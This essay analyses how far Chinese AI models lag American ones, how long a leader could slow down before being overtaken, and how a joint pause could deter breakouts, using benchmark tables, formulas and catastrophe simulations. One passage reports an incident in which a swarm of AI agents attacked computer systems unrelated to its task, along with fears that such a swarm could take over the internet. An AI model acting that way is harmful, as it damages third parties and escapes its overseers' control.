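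Past catch-up times can be used to check these forecasts. The table below uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 and covers every American model since April 2025 that raised the record score by more than one point.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to beat its score | Catch-up time (leader continuing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 months |
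| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by 1 September | More than 5.9 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | None by 1 September | More than 4.2 months |

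China took about seven months on average to match each of the five models it had matched. Scaling01's forecast of 11 months for Mythos Preview is longer mainly because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. It was about four points above the American trend, and Chinese developers would need another three or four months to gain those four points at their recent speed.

Checking whether China has now matched Mythos Preview is complicated because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results come in. Claude Fable 5, for example, has risen from 160 to 162.5. If Mythos Preview is still one point better than Fable 5, a Chinese model now needs about 163.5 rather than 161. No Chinese model had reached either score by 1 September, when the best were K3 at 157.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4.

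The strongest candidate since then is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 that Moonshot announced on 23 October. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. On the Progress Index, which Raschka used to measure its lag, it reached a level that American models first reached in September, with Claude Fable 5.1. By that measure it was better than Fable 5, and so probably better than Mythos Preview, which was announced six and a half months earlier.

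But scaling01's forecast was about the ECI, on which K3 had been further behind. If K3.1 Pro was about five months behind on the ECI in early December, it would be roughly level with Fable 5 and just short of Mythos Preview. That would require a five-point improvement over K3 in three months, which is a lot for a model of nearly the same size. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and in August the best Chinese model was still much worse than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. China had probably matched Mythos Preview on everyday tasks by December, but the evidence does not show that it had done so overall.

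The choice of scale matters even more for forecasts of when China will take the lead. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, but never on the ECI. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the trend in the shrinking lag between open and closed models to zero, and predicted that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December 2026. By Raschka's count, the best open model was 93 days behind on that date.

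### A scenario built on chips

The AI Futures Project based its forecast on chips instead of scores. In *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario for AI development, China stays three to six months behind through 2028. The group's *Why America Wins* gives the reasoning. In 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and the forecasters expected these shares to hold through 2027. They expected American chips to stay divided among competing companies, while China would start gathering two thirds of its chips into one national project in 2026. That project would have 10% of the world's total, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company.

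The forecast depends heavily on this pooling. By the earlier compute conversion, an advantage of 1.5 to 2 times amounts to a lead of two to three months if effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and three to five months if it grows sixfold. Without pooling, the contest would be more like one between OpenAI, with 5% to 10% of the world's chips, and DeepSeek, with 1%. At 13-fold growth, that five- to tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of eight to 11 months.

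The predicted lag has been about right so far, but China did not keep up in the predicted way. In late 2026 Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were still building competing models. IFP also estimated that the United States had about ten times as much compute available as China, twice the advantage the scenario assumed. Something else must have kept Chinese developers close, and distillation is the obvious candidate. The forecast could therefore fail if American companies stop distillation. The AI Futures Project expected AI to take over much of AI research in 2027 or 2028, so the most important part of the scenario is still untested.

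The forecasters think China's position will be much stronger if that happens later. They expect China to make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls poorly, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. Depending on enforcement, they think a slight American lead in 2027 could almost disappear by 2030, or a strong one could last beyond 2035.

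### Anthropic's forecast for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic published a forecast that depends on policy. If the United States and its allies stop chip smuggling, chip rental abroad and distillation, Anthropic thinks they could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. If the loopholes stay open, Anthropic expects China to be only a few months behind. It does not say how likely either outcome is.

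The lower end of the range is plausible. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That equals a lead of 11 months at 13-fold annual growth, or 16 months at sixfold. For a 24-month lead, the United States would need about 170 times as much compute at 13-fold growth, or 36 times as much at sixfold. Anthropic argues that the lead would grow because extra compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and because better models then help to build their successors. It does not calculate how many months this would add.

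Some of the conditions in Anthropic's forecast are starting to be met. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to restrict remote access to chips, although the bill had not passed the Senate by May. The administration tightened the rules on renting chips in the autumn, and American companies made distillation harder. If Anthropic is right and these measures hold, the lag should grow well beyond its recent range during 2027.

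Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, criticises seven of the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. The first is about when AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will arrive. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected it by 2026 or 2027, and now the company says 2028. Ding has been hearing that AGI is two years away since he entered the field in 2017.

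The arrival date of transformative AI matters because chip controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry. If transformative AI arrives in two years, Chinese chips will come too late to make much difference. If AI takes a decade to affect national power, as Ding thinks likely, the controls may have helped China by then. The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress than Ding does, but agrees that a later date would favour China.

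Ding also doubts that armies could put new AI capabilities to use within weeks, since electricity took decades to transform them. As a recent example, he cites three OpenAI engineers who had AI write all the code for a product and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up its code. He also does not accept that China would use AI more widely if its models were nearly as good. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, a lead would be worth less to whoever held it, but it would not necessarily be shorter.

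His reply on distillation is weaker. He questions whether a company that agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books should complain about copying, but that is irrelevant to how many months copying saves. He also says little about AI speeding up AI research, though Anthropic's higher figures seem to depend on it. But he is right that two scenarios are too few. Anthropic describes a lead of a few months and a lead of at least 12 months, but nothing in between.

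### Estimates that follow the news

Officials and commentators often estimate catch-up time without giving a method, and their estimates can change quickly. Before K3, American policymakers and AI leaders took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

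Four days after K3's announcement, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By late November, Tom's Hardware warned of a nine-month lag.

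Epoch AI's scores moved much less. The day before K3's announcement, the best Chinese model was seven to eight months behind. K3 cut the lag to between four and a half and five and a half months. By 1 September no better Chinese model had appeared, so the lag had grown back to six or seven months. K3 was an advance of about three months, but commentators treated it as if it had ended the American lead.

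### How each assumption changes the answer

| Assumption | What would shorten the catch-up time | What would lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a match | One popular skill, or scores on public tests | A broad range of skills, including private tests |
| Which models count | Only those on public release | Those inside the laboratories too |
| Growth of compute | China gets foreign chips or makes its own | Controls tighten and American companies keep outspending Chinese ones |
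| Access to the leader's outputs | Distillation continues | American companies block it |
| Theft of weights | China steals them | American security holds |
| National crash programme | China pools its chips and the United States does not | Chinese companies stay separate |
| AI that speeds up AI research | China gets it soon afterwards | The leader gets it first and keeps it private |

Whether K3 has caught up depends on what counts as a match. In Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), K3 scored 1,679 points and Fable 5, which had come out only 37 days earlier, scored 1,631. But The Decoder reports that K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, while some American models solved close to 90%. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, so the true gap may be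 larger than the ECI measures.

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* forecasts that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the Americans, and sets a stricter test for that forecast. The laboratory's model must come first on a major, broad leaderboard and stay there through routine updates, so a win in front-end coding would not count. Even a broad ranking can shift when its makers change the tests, as Artificial Analysis did in November. After that change, Tom's Hardware put K3.1 Pro 18 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, while EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

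Measuring a lead from when a company first uses a model internally makes the lead longer, but doesn't change the date a rival matches the model. Scaling01's estimate of 11 months for Mythos Preview becomes more than 12 if the count starts when Anthropic's staff began using it. In July, scaling01 suspected that American companies had already finished training their next models, including Fable 5.1, which came out in September. American laboratories may therefore already have had better models than the ones K3 was competing with.

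Anyone who extends a trend also assumes that compute will keep growing as it has. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's production of computing power falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. If the whole American advantage in compute also doubled, China's lag would grow by about three months. Thezvi thinks Moonshot's K3 owed much of its improvement to its size, and that it will be a while before Moonshot can make another such jump. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because only companies with real revenue can keep attracting investment.

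The trends also come from years when Chinese developers could learn from American models fairly easily. If IFP is right that distillation saves them about 6.5 months, a forecast based on those years will be too short once American companies' defences against distillation start to work. Scaling01's 11-month forecast also assumes that American developers keep producing better models to copy, so China would probably take longer if those developers stopped.

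Theft is hard to include in a forecast because it happens all at once. Suppose China would need 12 months to match a model on its own, but has a one-in-four chance of stealing the weights as soon as they exist. The average catch-up time would be nine months, but the actual time would be either zero or 12. A government that planned for nine months would be unprepared for a theft and too pessimistic if none occurred. In *AI 2027*, China steals American secrets and weights but never fully catches up because it has fewer chips.

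Trend lines don't show how China would respond to a shock, such as an American breakthrough that frightened its leaders. Forecasters of the Soviet bomb went wrong partly because they underestimated how much Stalin would sacrifice for it. If the Chinese government pooled chips to raise its leading project's share of the world's total from 1% to 10%, the increase would be worth about 11 months at 13-fold annual growth. Pooling would take time, however. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, which the project itself calls quick, it begins in 2026 and is nearly complete by 2027. The United States could respond by pooling its own chips. If both countries pooled everything, the United States would have a fivefold advantage, worth seven to eight months.

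A crash programme could add researchers and power stations more easily than chips, but they would help less than chips would. The AI Futures Project estimates that even a thousandfold increase in the number of top researchers would speed up progress only 25-fold, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Qian notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cannot use it for AI without enough advanced chips and memory. Qian also doubts that researchers returning to China will change much. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

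AI that speeds up AI research could outweigh everything else in the table. If the leader gets it first, a lag of a few months could soon represent years of progress at the old pace. But China would have help from AI too. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already use American models in their own research. K3 also matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, a test of writing software that makes AI chips run more efficiently, which is useful for running experiments. How far the two countries diverge would depend partly on whether the American companies kept their best research models to themselves.

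### Who benefits from a high or low number

Anthropic forecasts a long lead if the government adopts the policies Anthropic wants, and a short one otherwise. Those policies would also weaken its Chinese competitors. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) notes that American AI companies and policymakers began warning about China's rise just as Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking valuations of a trillion dollars, and that the warnings have raised the possibility of a ban on Chinese models. The American companies would gain much from a ban, because Chinese models can be much cheaper to use. When Bloomberg Businessweek built the same online shop with two models, it cost $11.91 with the Chinese model K3 and $48.99 with the American model Fable 5.

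The Chinese government benefits if the gap looks small, because that suggests American controls have failed. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. That figure is not necessarily propaganda, since Bloomberg Intelligence had reported a record low of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. But these percentages depend on the scoring scale and cannot be converted directly into months. Executives at Chinese laboratories are more pessimistic than their government and say the chip shortage is holding them back, though they have a motive to say so because they want to buy more chips.

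A small gap can be used to support more than one policy. In Washington, opponents of regulation can use it to argue that the United States cannot risk slowing down. Fortune suggested that K3's early arrival might persuade the government to loosen its controls on American companies' models, or might strengthen those who want to damage China's AI industry as much as possible.

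## How long a leader could slow down before being overtaken

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

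Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent it on safety. But in a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that pacing in democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian states. If democracies slow down by more than their lead, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead. In a follow-up essay in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his own figures, the extra time he wants is at least as long as the US lead.

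President Trump rejected any slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. He also said that the only safeguard AI needs is a strong and wise president, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*. Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX generally supported Amodei but did not address his comments on China.

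By contrast, the blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is so far behind that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Whether he or Trump is right depends on how long China would take to catch up, and on whether American companies would stop or only slow down.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Amodei's limit is exact if the follower learns nothing from the leader. For example, a leader six months ahead of a follower that advances at the same speed can pause for six months before the two are level. But a follower that copies the leader will slow down when the leader stops, because it runs out of things to copy. Gan calculates how much extra time this gives the leader.

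Let G be the capability gap when the leader halts. Let a be the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and d the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower then gains a + dG points a month.

1. Before the halt, the follower was keeping pace, so the leader was also gaining a + dG points a month. The lag is the time the leader took to cover the gap at that speed, which is G/(a + dG).
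2. After the halt, the gap shrinks by whatever the follower gains. As the gap shrinks, dG shrinks with it, and the follower slows down until only its own research is left.
3. To find the total time, divide the gap into thin slices. The follower crosses each slice in a time equal to its width divided by the follower's speed at that point. Adding up the slices, from the full gap down to zero, gives the catch-up time:

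T = ln(1 + dG/a) / d.

Suppose the gap G is 1 point, with a = 0.034 and d = 0.133. The follower gains 0.167 points a month before the halt, so the lag is 1/0.167, or 6 months. Since dG/a is 3.9, the catch-up time is ln(1 + 3.9)/0.133, or 12 months.

| Months since the leader halted | Gap | Follower's monthly progress | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.167 | 80% |
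| 3 | 0.59 | 0.112 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.075 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.050 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.034 | 0% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months, and needs another six for the rest.

The leader can gain time by reducing either the follower's own research (a) or diffusion (d). Halving either one in this example raises the catch-up time from 12 to about 16 months. The effects are equal only because the catch-up time here is twice the lag. If the lag were four months and the catch-up time still 12, a small cut in diffusion would gain the leader twice as much time as the same percentage cut in the follower's own research.

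According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, which would slow China's own research. He also wants better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which would reduce diffusion. If all diffusion stopped on the day the leader halted, the follower in the example would need 29 months to catch up.

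### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei does not propose a halt, and a leader that only slows down can stay ahead for much longer. If the leader advances by v points a month, the gap grows by v and shrinks by a + dG. It settles where these balance, at

G = (v − a) / d.

As long as v is greater than a, this gap is above zero and the follower never overtakes. In the example, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's full speed, so the leader could slow to a quarter of its full speed and stay ahead indefinitely, though only just. The table shows how much of its lead the leader would keep at different speeds.

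| Leader's speed | Gap after a year | Eventual outcome | Catch-up time if the leader halted after that year (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | Gap stays at 1.00 | 12.0 |
| Three quarters | 0.75 | Gap settles at 0.69 | 10.3 |
| Half | 0.50 | Gap settles at 0.37 | 8.1 |
| A quarter | 0.25 | Gap settles at 0.06 | 5.1 |
| A tenth | 0.10 | Follower overtakes after 16 months | 2.5 |
| Halted | 0 | Follower overtakes after 12 months | 0 |

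A leader can therefore delay for longer in total than its lead would suggest. Suppose American companies were a year of full-speed work away from transformative AI. At half speed they would take two years, which would give safety researchers one of the extra years Amodei wants. A rival would then need about seven months to catch up.

The timing of a slowdown also matters, because an early pause preserves more of the leader's final lead than a late one. The leader could take the same two years by halting for one year and working at full speed for the other. If it halted first, the follower would draw level after a year, leaving the leader exposed in the middle, but the leader would then pull away again and finish with a catch-up time of nearly 11 months. If it worked at full speed first and halted just before the end, the follower would be level with it when the lead matters most.

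This example keeps the follower's own research constant. In Gan's full model, which also includes growing compute and AI that speeds up AI research, the leader can slow down even more. At full speed, the leader's companies spend half their compute on making AI more capable. When the two countries have equally capable AI, the follower's own research moves at 13% of the leader's full speed, so the leader only has to match that pace to stay in front. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the compute spent on it, so the leader needs only 1.7% of the research compute it would use at full speed, or slightly under 0.9% of its total compute. If it spends only 0.5% of the total, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

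### Where the six and 12 months come from

The formula's accuracy depends on a and d, which nobody has measured for China. Gan chose values that fit two judgements by the AI Futures Project, a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. Gan took the middle of the range for the lead and worked out how much China must depend on diffusion for both figures to be true.

If the catch-up time is 12 months, a lag of four months implies that diffusion accounts for 94% of China's progress, a lag of six months implies 80%, and a lag of eight months implies 58%. Gan derived these percentages from the 12-month figure, so they can't be used as evidence for it.

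ChinaTalk's estimates from December 2026 are roughly consistent with a catch-up time of about 12 months. They put China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely. On its own, China should therefore reach today's American level in about 13 to 14 months if it advances as fast as American companies did. It would probably get there sooner after an American halt, because it would keep everything it had already learned. The estimates are uncertain because they depend on the Institute for Progress's figures for compute and distillation.

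The two accounts agree much less about what would happen if the United States slowed down without stopping. In Gan's account, a follower that has to work alone falls steadily further behind. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that the follower would stay a fixed distance behind because its own research moves as fast as the leader's, so it would eventually overtake any leader that slowed down for good. If American companies worked at half speed, they would lose a month of progress every two months, and China would catch up after roughly 27 months.

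The truth is probably between these accounts. The figure of 13 to 14 months already reflects methods that Chinese developers learned from American companies. If American companies discovered less, Chinese developers would have less to learn from them and would progress more slowly too. Still, a slowdown of about a year looks much safer for the American lead than an indefinite one.

### Limiting inputs and delaying releases

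ChinaTalk examines two ways the United States might slow down. The government could limit what companies put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work. Or it could make companies wait longer before releasing new models, to allow time for testing.

Limits on inputs would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk does not expect them to eliminate it. Each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than one might expect. By the compute conversion used earlier, halving their research compute would set American companies back a little over three months.

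A fixed cap, however, is different from a one-time cut. If the United States froze its companies' compute at its current level and Chinese compute tripled every year, a 16-fold American advantage would disappear in about two and a half years.

Delaying releases has a different effect, because it also delays Chinese companies' chance to learn from the models. Suppose that following American models is worth six months of progress to China. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the best models inside each country's laboratories might stay the same or even grow.

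In Gan's formula, a release delay works roughly like a lower value of d. If a delay halved diffusion and American companies kept working at full speed, the gap in the earlier example would eventually double. The lag would rise from six months to about nine after the first year, and eventually to 12. ChinaTalk notes that the government could combine delays with limits on inputs. If American companies worked at half speed and diffusion was also half as fast, the catch-up time would settle at 13 to 14 months, slightly longer than with neither measure.

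Release delays would do little to reduce some of the dangers Amodei describes. ChinaTalk does not count such delays as pacing, because companies would keep building more capable models and could use them internally to build the next ones. Delays also would not stop a spy from stealing a model's weights before its release.

Longer delays before American models are released would make China look closer than it is. If American companies waited six months longer and Chinese companies carried on as before, the public lag could fall from seven months to one. It would grow again only as the lack of new American models slowed Chinese developers. In the meantime, officials would probably hear that China had almost caught up.

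Both policies would cost American companies money. ChinaTalk expects them to lose revenue, but doubts that it would all go to their Chinese competitors.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and still keep its lead more easily than many people think, which strengthens the case for regulating without waiting for an agreement with China. That seems right for the modest delays it considers, but it is less certain for limits that last for years, because the result would then depend on how fast China can advance by itself.

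### Proposals for slowing down alone

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Futures Project responded with proposals for domestic steps the United States could take. ChinaTalk also lists American pacing plans from Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought and Anton Leicht of Carnegie. According to ChinaTalk, nobody had combined such plans with estimates of how much China depends on American work, so it was unclear how the plans would affect Chinese AI.

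*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines proposed American legislation. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants companies to assess the risks of each frontier model, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The White House has since recommended similar evaluators, so Trump, who opposes slowing down, does not oppose everything Amodei proposed.

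The part of the outline that would slow development most is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after building a significantly better model, a company could not use it to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures would gain.

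| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that a company applies the wait to every improvement in its models. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be substantial for Anthropic's position among those companies, but it hardly affects the national lead.

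None of these measures would use up a six-month lead, even if China did not slow down. Ordinary safety rules would use up even less of it. Astral Codex Ten estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race with China by perhaps 1% to 2%. A rule that reduced American companies' compute by 2% would shorten their lead by about three days, based on the compute conversion.

Lifland argues that much more delay is necessary. The AI Futures Project believes the slowdown must last many years, longer than any plausible American lead, because it does not think researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI to help them. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate.

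If China refused and seemed determined to race, the AI Futures Project's Plan B is for the United States to resume as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic's safety standards are far too low and that Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful work can make the risks very small.

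Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take rather than how quickly China could catch up. The United States could plausibly give researchers one extra year by slowing down alone, but ten years is unrealistic under any of the catch-up estimates.

### When slowing down alone could backfire

The 12-month estimate assumes that 81% of China's progress comes from diffusion, meaning what it learns from American companies. Gan also considers followers that are still six months behind but do more of their own research. The catch-up time falls to nine months if diffusion's share is 61%, to 7.6 months if it is 41%, and to six months if there is no diffusion. A follower that didn't need to copy and had as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months.

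The same lag can therefore give the leader very different amounts of time to slow down. If Chinese companies learn to do without American models, or China makes many more of its own chips, the United States could lose half of that time without any change in the published comparisons.

Growing compute has a similar effect. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of the follower's own research every year, even before accounting for better AI. Doubling that speed (a in the worked example) cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. The same capability gap may therefore give a leader less time if it pauses next year than if it pauses today.

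The simple formula exaggerates how much time the leader gains by cutting diffusion, because the follower's compute keeps growing during the longer wait. In Gan's full model, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15, compared with 16 in the simple example. Slowing the follower's own research by 25% adds about one and a half months, and halving the growth rate of its research capacity adds the same amount to within a few days.

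In Gan's simulation, some limits on the leader's companies can make the world less safe when the follower keeps racing. The simulation covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get through this period, and there is a 75% chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research advances half as fast as the leader's. The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe.

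| Leader's policy | Total chance of catastrophe | Part of it caused by the follower | Total if the danger lasts until both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause at the start, with extra safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 5% of compute on capability, 25% on safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| 2.5% on capability, 5% on safety | 57% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.85% on capability, 5% on safety | 72% | 59% | 72% |
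| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Research may use only older models | 87% | 36% | 97% |

If there is no follower, capping monthly risk reduces the danger from the leader's own AI to 65%, and allowing research to use only older models reduces it to 68%. But both policies slow development most near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, so two countries run extremely dangerous AI for longer. A pause at the start avoids this and, in the simple example, also preserves more of the lead.

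The rule about older models closely resembles Amodei's waiting period, so this result deserves attention from people drafting American laws. It does not show that a wait of 60 to 90 days would be harmful, because Gan chose the length of the lag and most of the other inputs are judgements. The first two columns of percentages also assume that all danger ends when the first country finishes, for example because it uses its AI to protect the world. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, the rule about older models reduces it slightly, from 99% to 97%, and the early pause looks much less effective, at 94%.

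The table also gives a reason not to slow down as much as the lead allows. The leader can spend as little as a constant 0.85% of compute on capability and still finish first, but this takes 47 months, during which the follower causes most of the danger. If the danger ends when the first country finishes, the leader does better with 2.5%, and better still with 5% if it also spends much more on safety. The AI Futures Project's Plan B would run into this problem unless the United States also slowed China or made China's AI safer.

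A rule that ignored foreign rivals could do even worse. Gan recommended that three competing companies all move at the same very slow pace, but when the model includes a foreign follower, that pace would let the follower overtake them after about 14 months.

### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. Several people in Washington similarly told Qian that stricter export controls and action against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with pacing. None of them could say how large a lead would be enough, so Qian concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", which doesn't specify how large the lead must be before the slowdown begins.

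Qian thinks the difficulty is more psychological than technical. People still remember the shock of DeepSeek's success and suspect China has some advantage that the tests miss. They worry about China's data, talent and electricity, and also that its businesses will use AI more widely or that foreign developers will choose Chinese models. When one worry proves weak, another can replace it. Even someone who accepts that China is behind at the frontier may oppose slowing down, because the frontier looks like the only place where America is ahead.

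In response to these worries, Qian argues that Chinese surveillance doesn't produce the large advantage in data that many people believe it does. Raw data is useful mainly for the first stage of training, and for that stage American and Chinese companies use largely the same, mostly Western, internet. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and China's biggest apps keep outsiders from collecting what their users write. Chinese companies also have little reason to share data with one another. On talent, Qian notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

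In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that the idea of a lead is clear enough to guide policy. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. Bauschard argues that Amodei does not show how a small advantage in models would produce military domination, or why it would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances, and asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. China's first reaction was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a veiled call to contain China, according to TVN24.

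Some of the reluctance to name a number comes from uncertainty rather than anxiety. If the catch-up time is about twice the lag, a government that does not know whether the lag is three months or eight cannot tell whether it could halt for six months or 16. It would learn of a serious mistake only after losing the lead. But a larger lead would not remove that uncertainty, and Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any limit on the speed of AI.

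Trying to widen the lead could also defeat its purpose. Qian notes that, besides export controls and action against distillation, the obvious way to widen it is to advance American AI, including by having AI build its own successors. That last process is the one Amodei most wants to slow down.

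## How the lag limits an agreement between rivals

A leader that pauses alone runs out of time when its rival catches up. If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, so the pause can last longer. In Gan's simulation, a one-year pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% if the leader pauses alone, and to 27% if both countries pause. A joint pause can also last two years, which cuts the chance to 7%, or three, which cuts it to 2.3%. But if the danger lasts until both countries finish, a two-year joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

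The main threat to a joint pause is a breakout. The country that keeps the agreement stays paused until it discovers the other's secret work, and then needs time to restart its own programme. If the follower is the one that cheats, the leader keeps its lead only if

time to detect + time to respond < the follower's catch-up time.

Suppose inspectors would take ten months to notice a breakout and the leader would take one month to restart. The leader would then resume work after 11 months, just in time if the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If the follower needs only nine, it will have passed the leader before anyone notices the breakout.

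### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan uses a simple game to work out when two governments would sign such an agreement and keep to it. Each values survival at 1 point and full control over the future at 4 more. They split control equally unless one breaks out successfully. A government loses 0.8 points if it develops AI and 0.2 if it pauses.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
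|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that advances gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances, so both countries advance and each get 1.0.

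Monitoring can change this, because a country that learns of a breakout in time will restart its own programme. The threat to restart is believable because restarting is worth 1.0 to that country and waiting is worth only 0.6. Gan calculates how much monitoring is enough.

1. If p is the chance of catching a breakout in time, breaking out is worth 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p on average.
2. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, so a country will keep it if p is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%.
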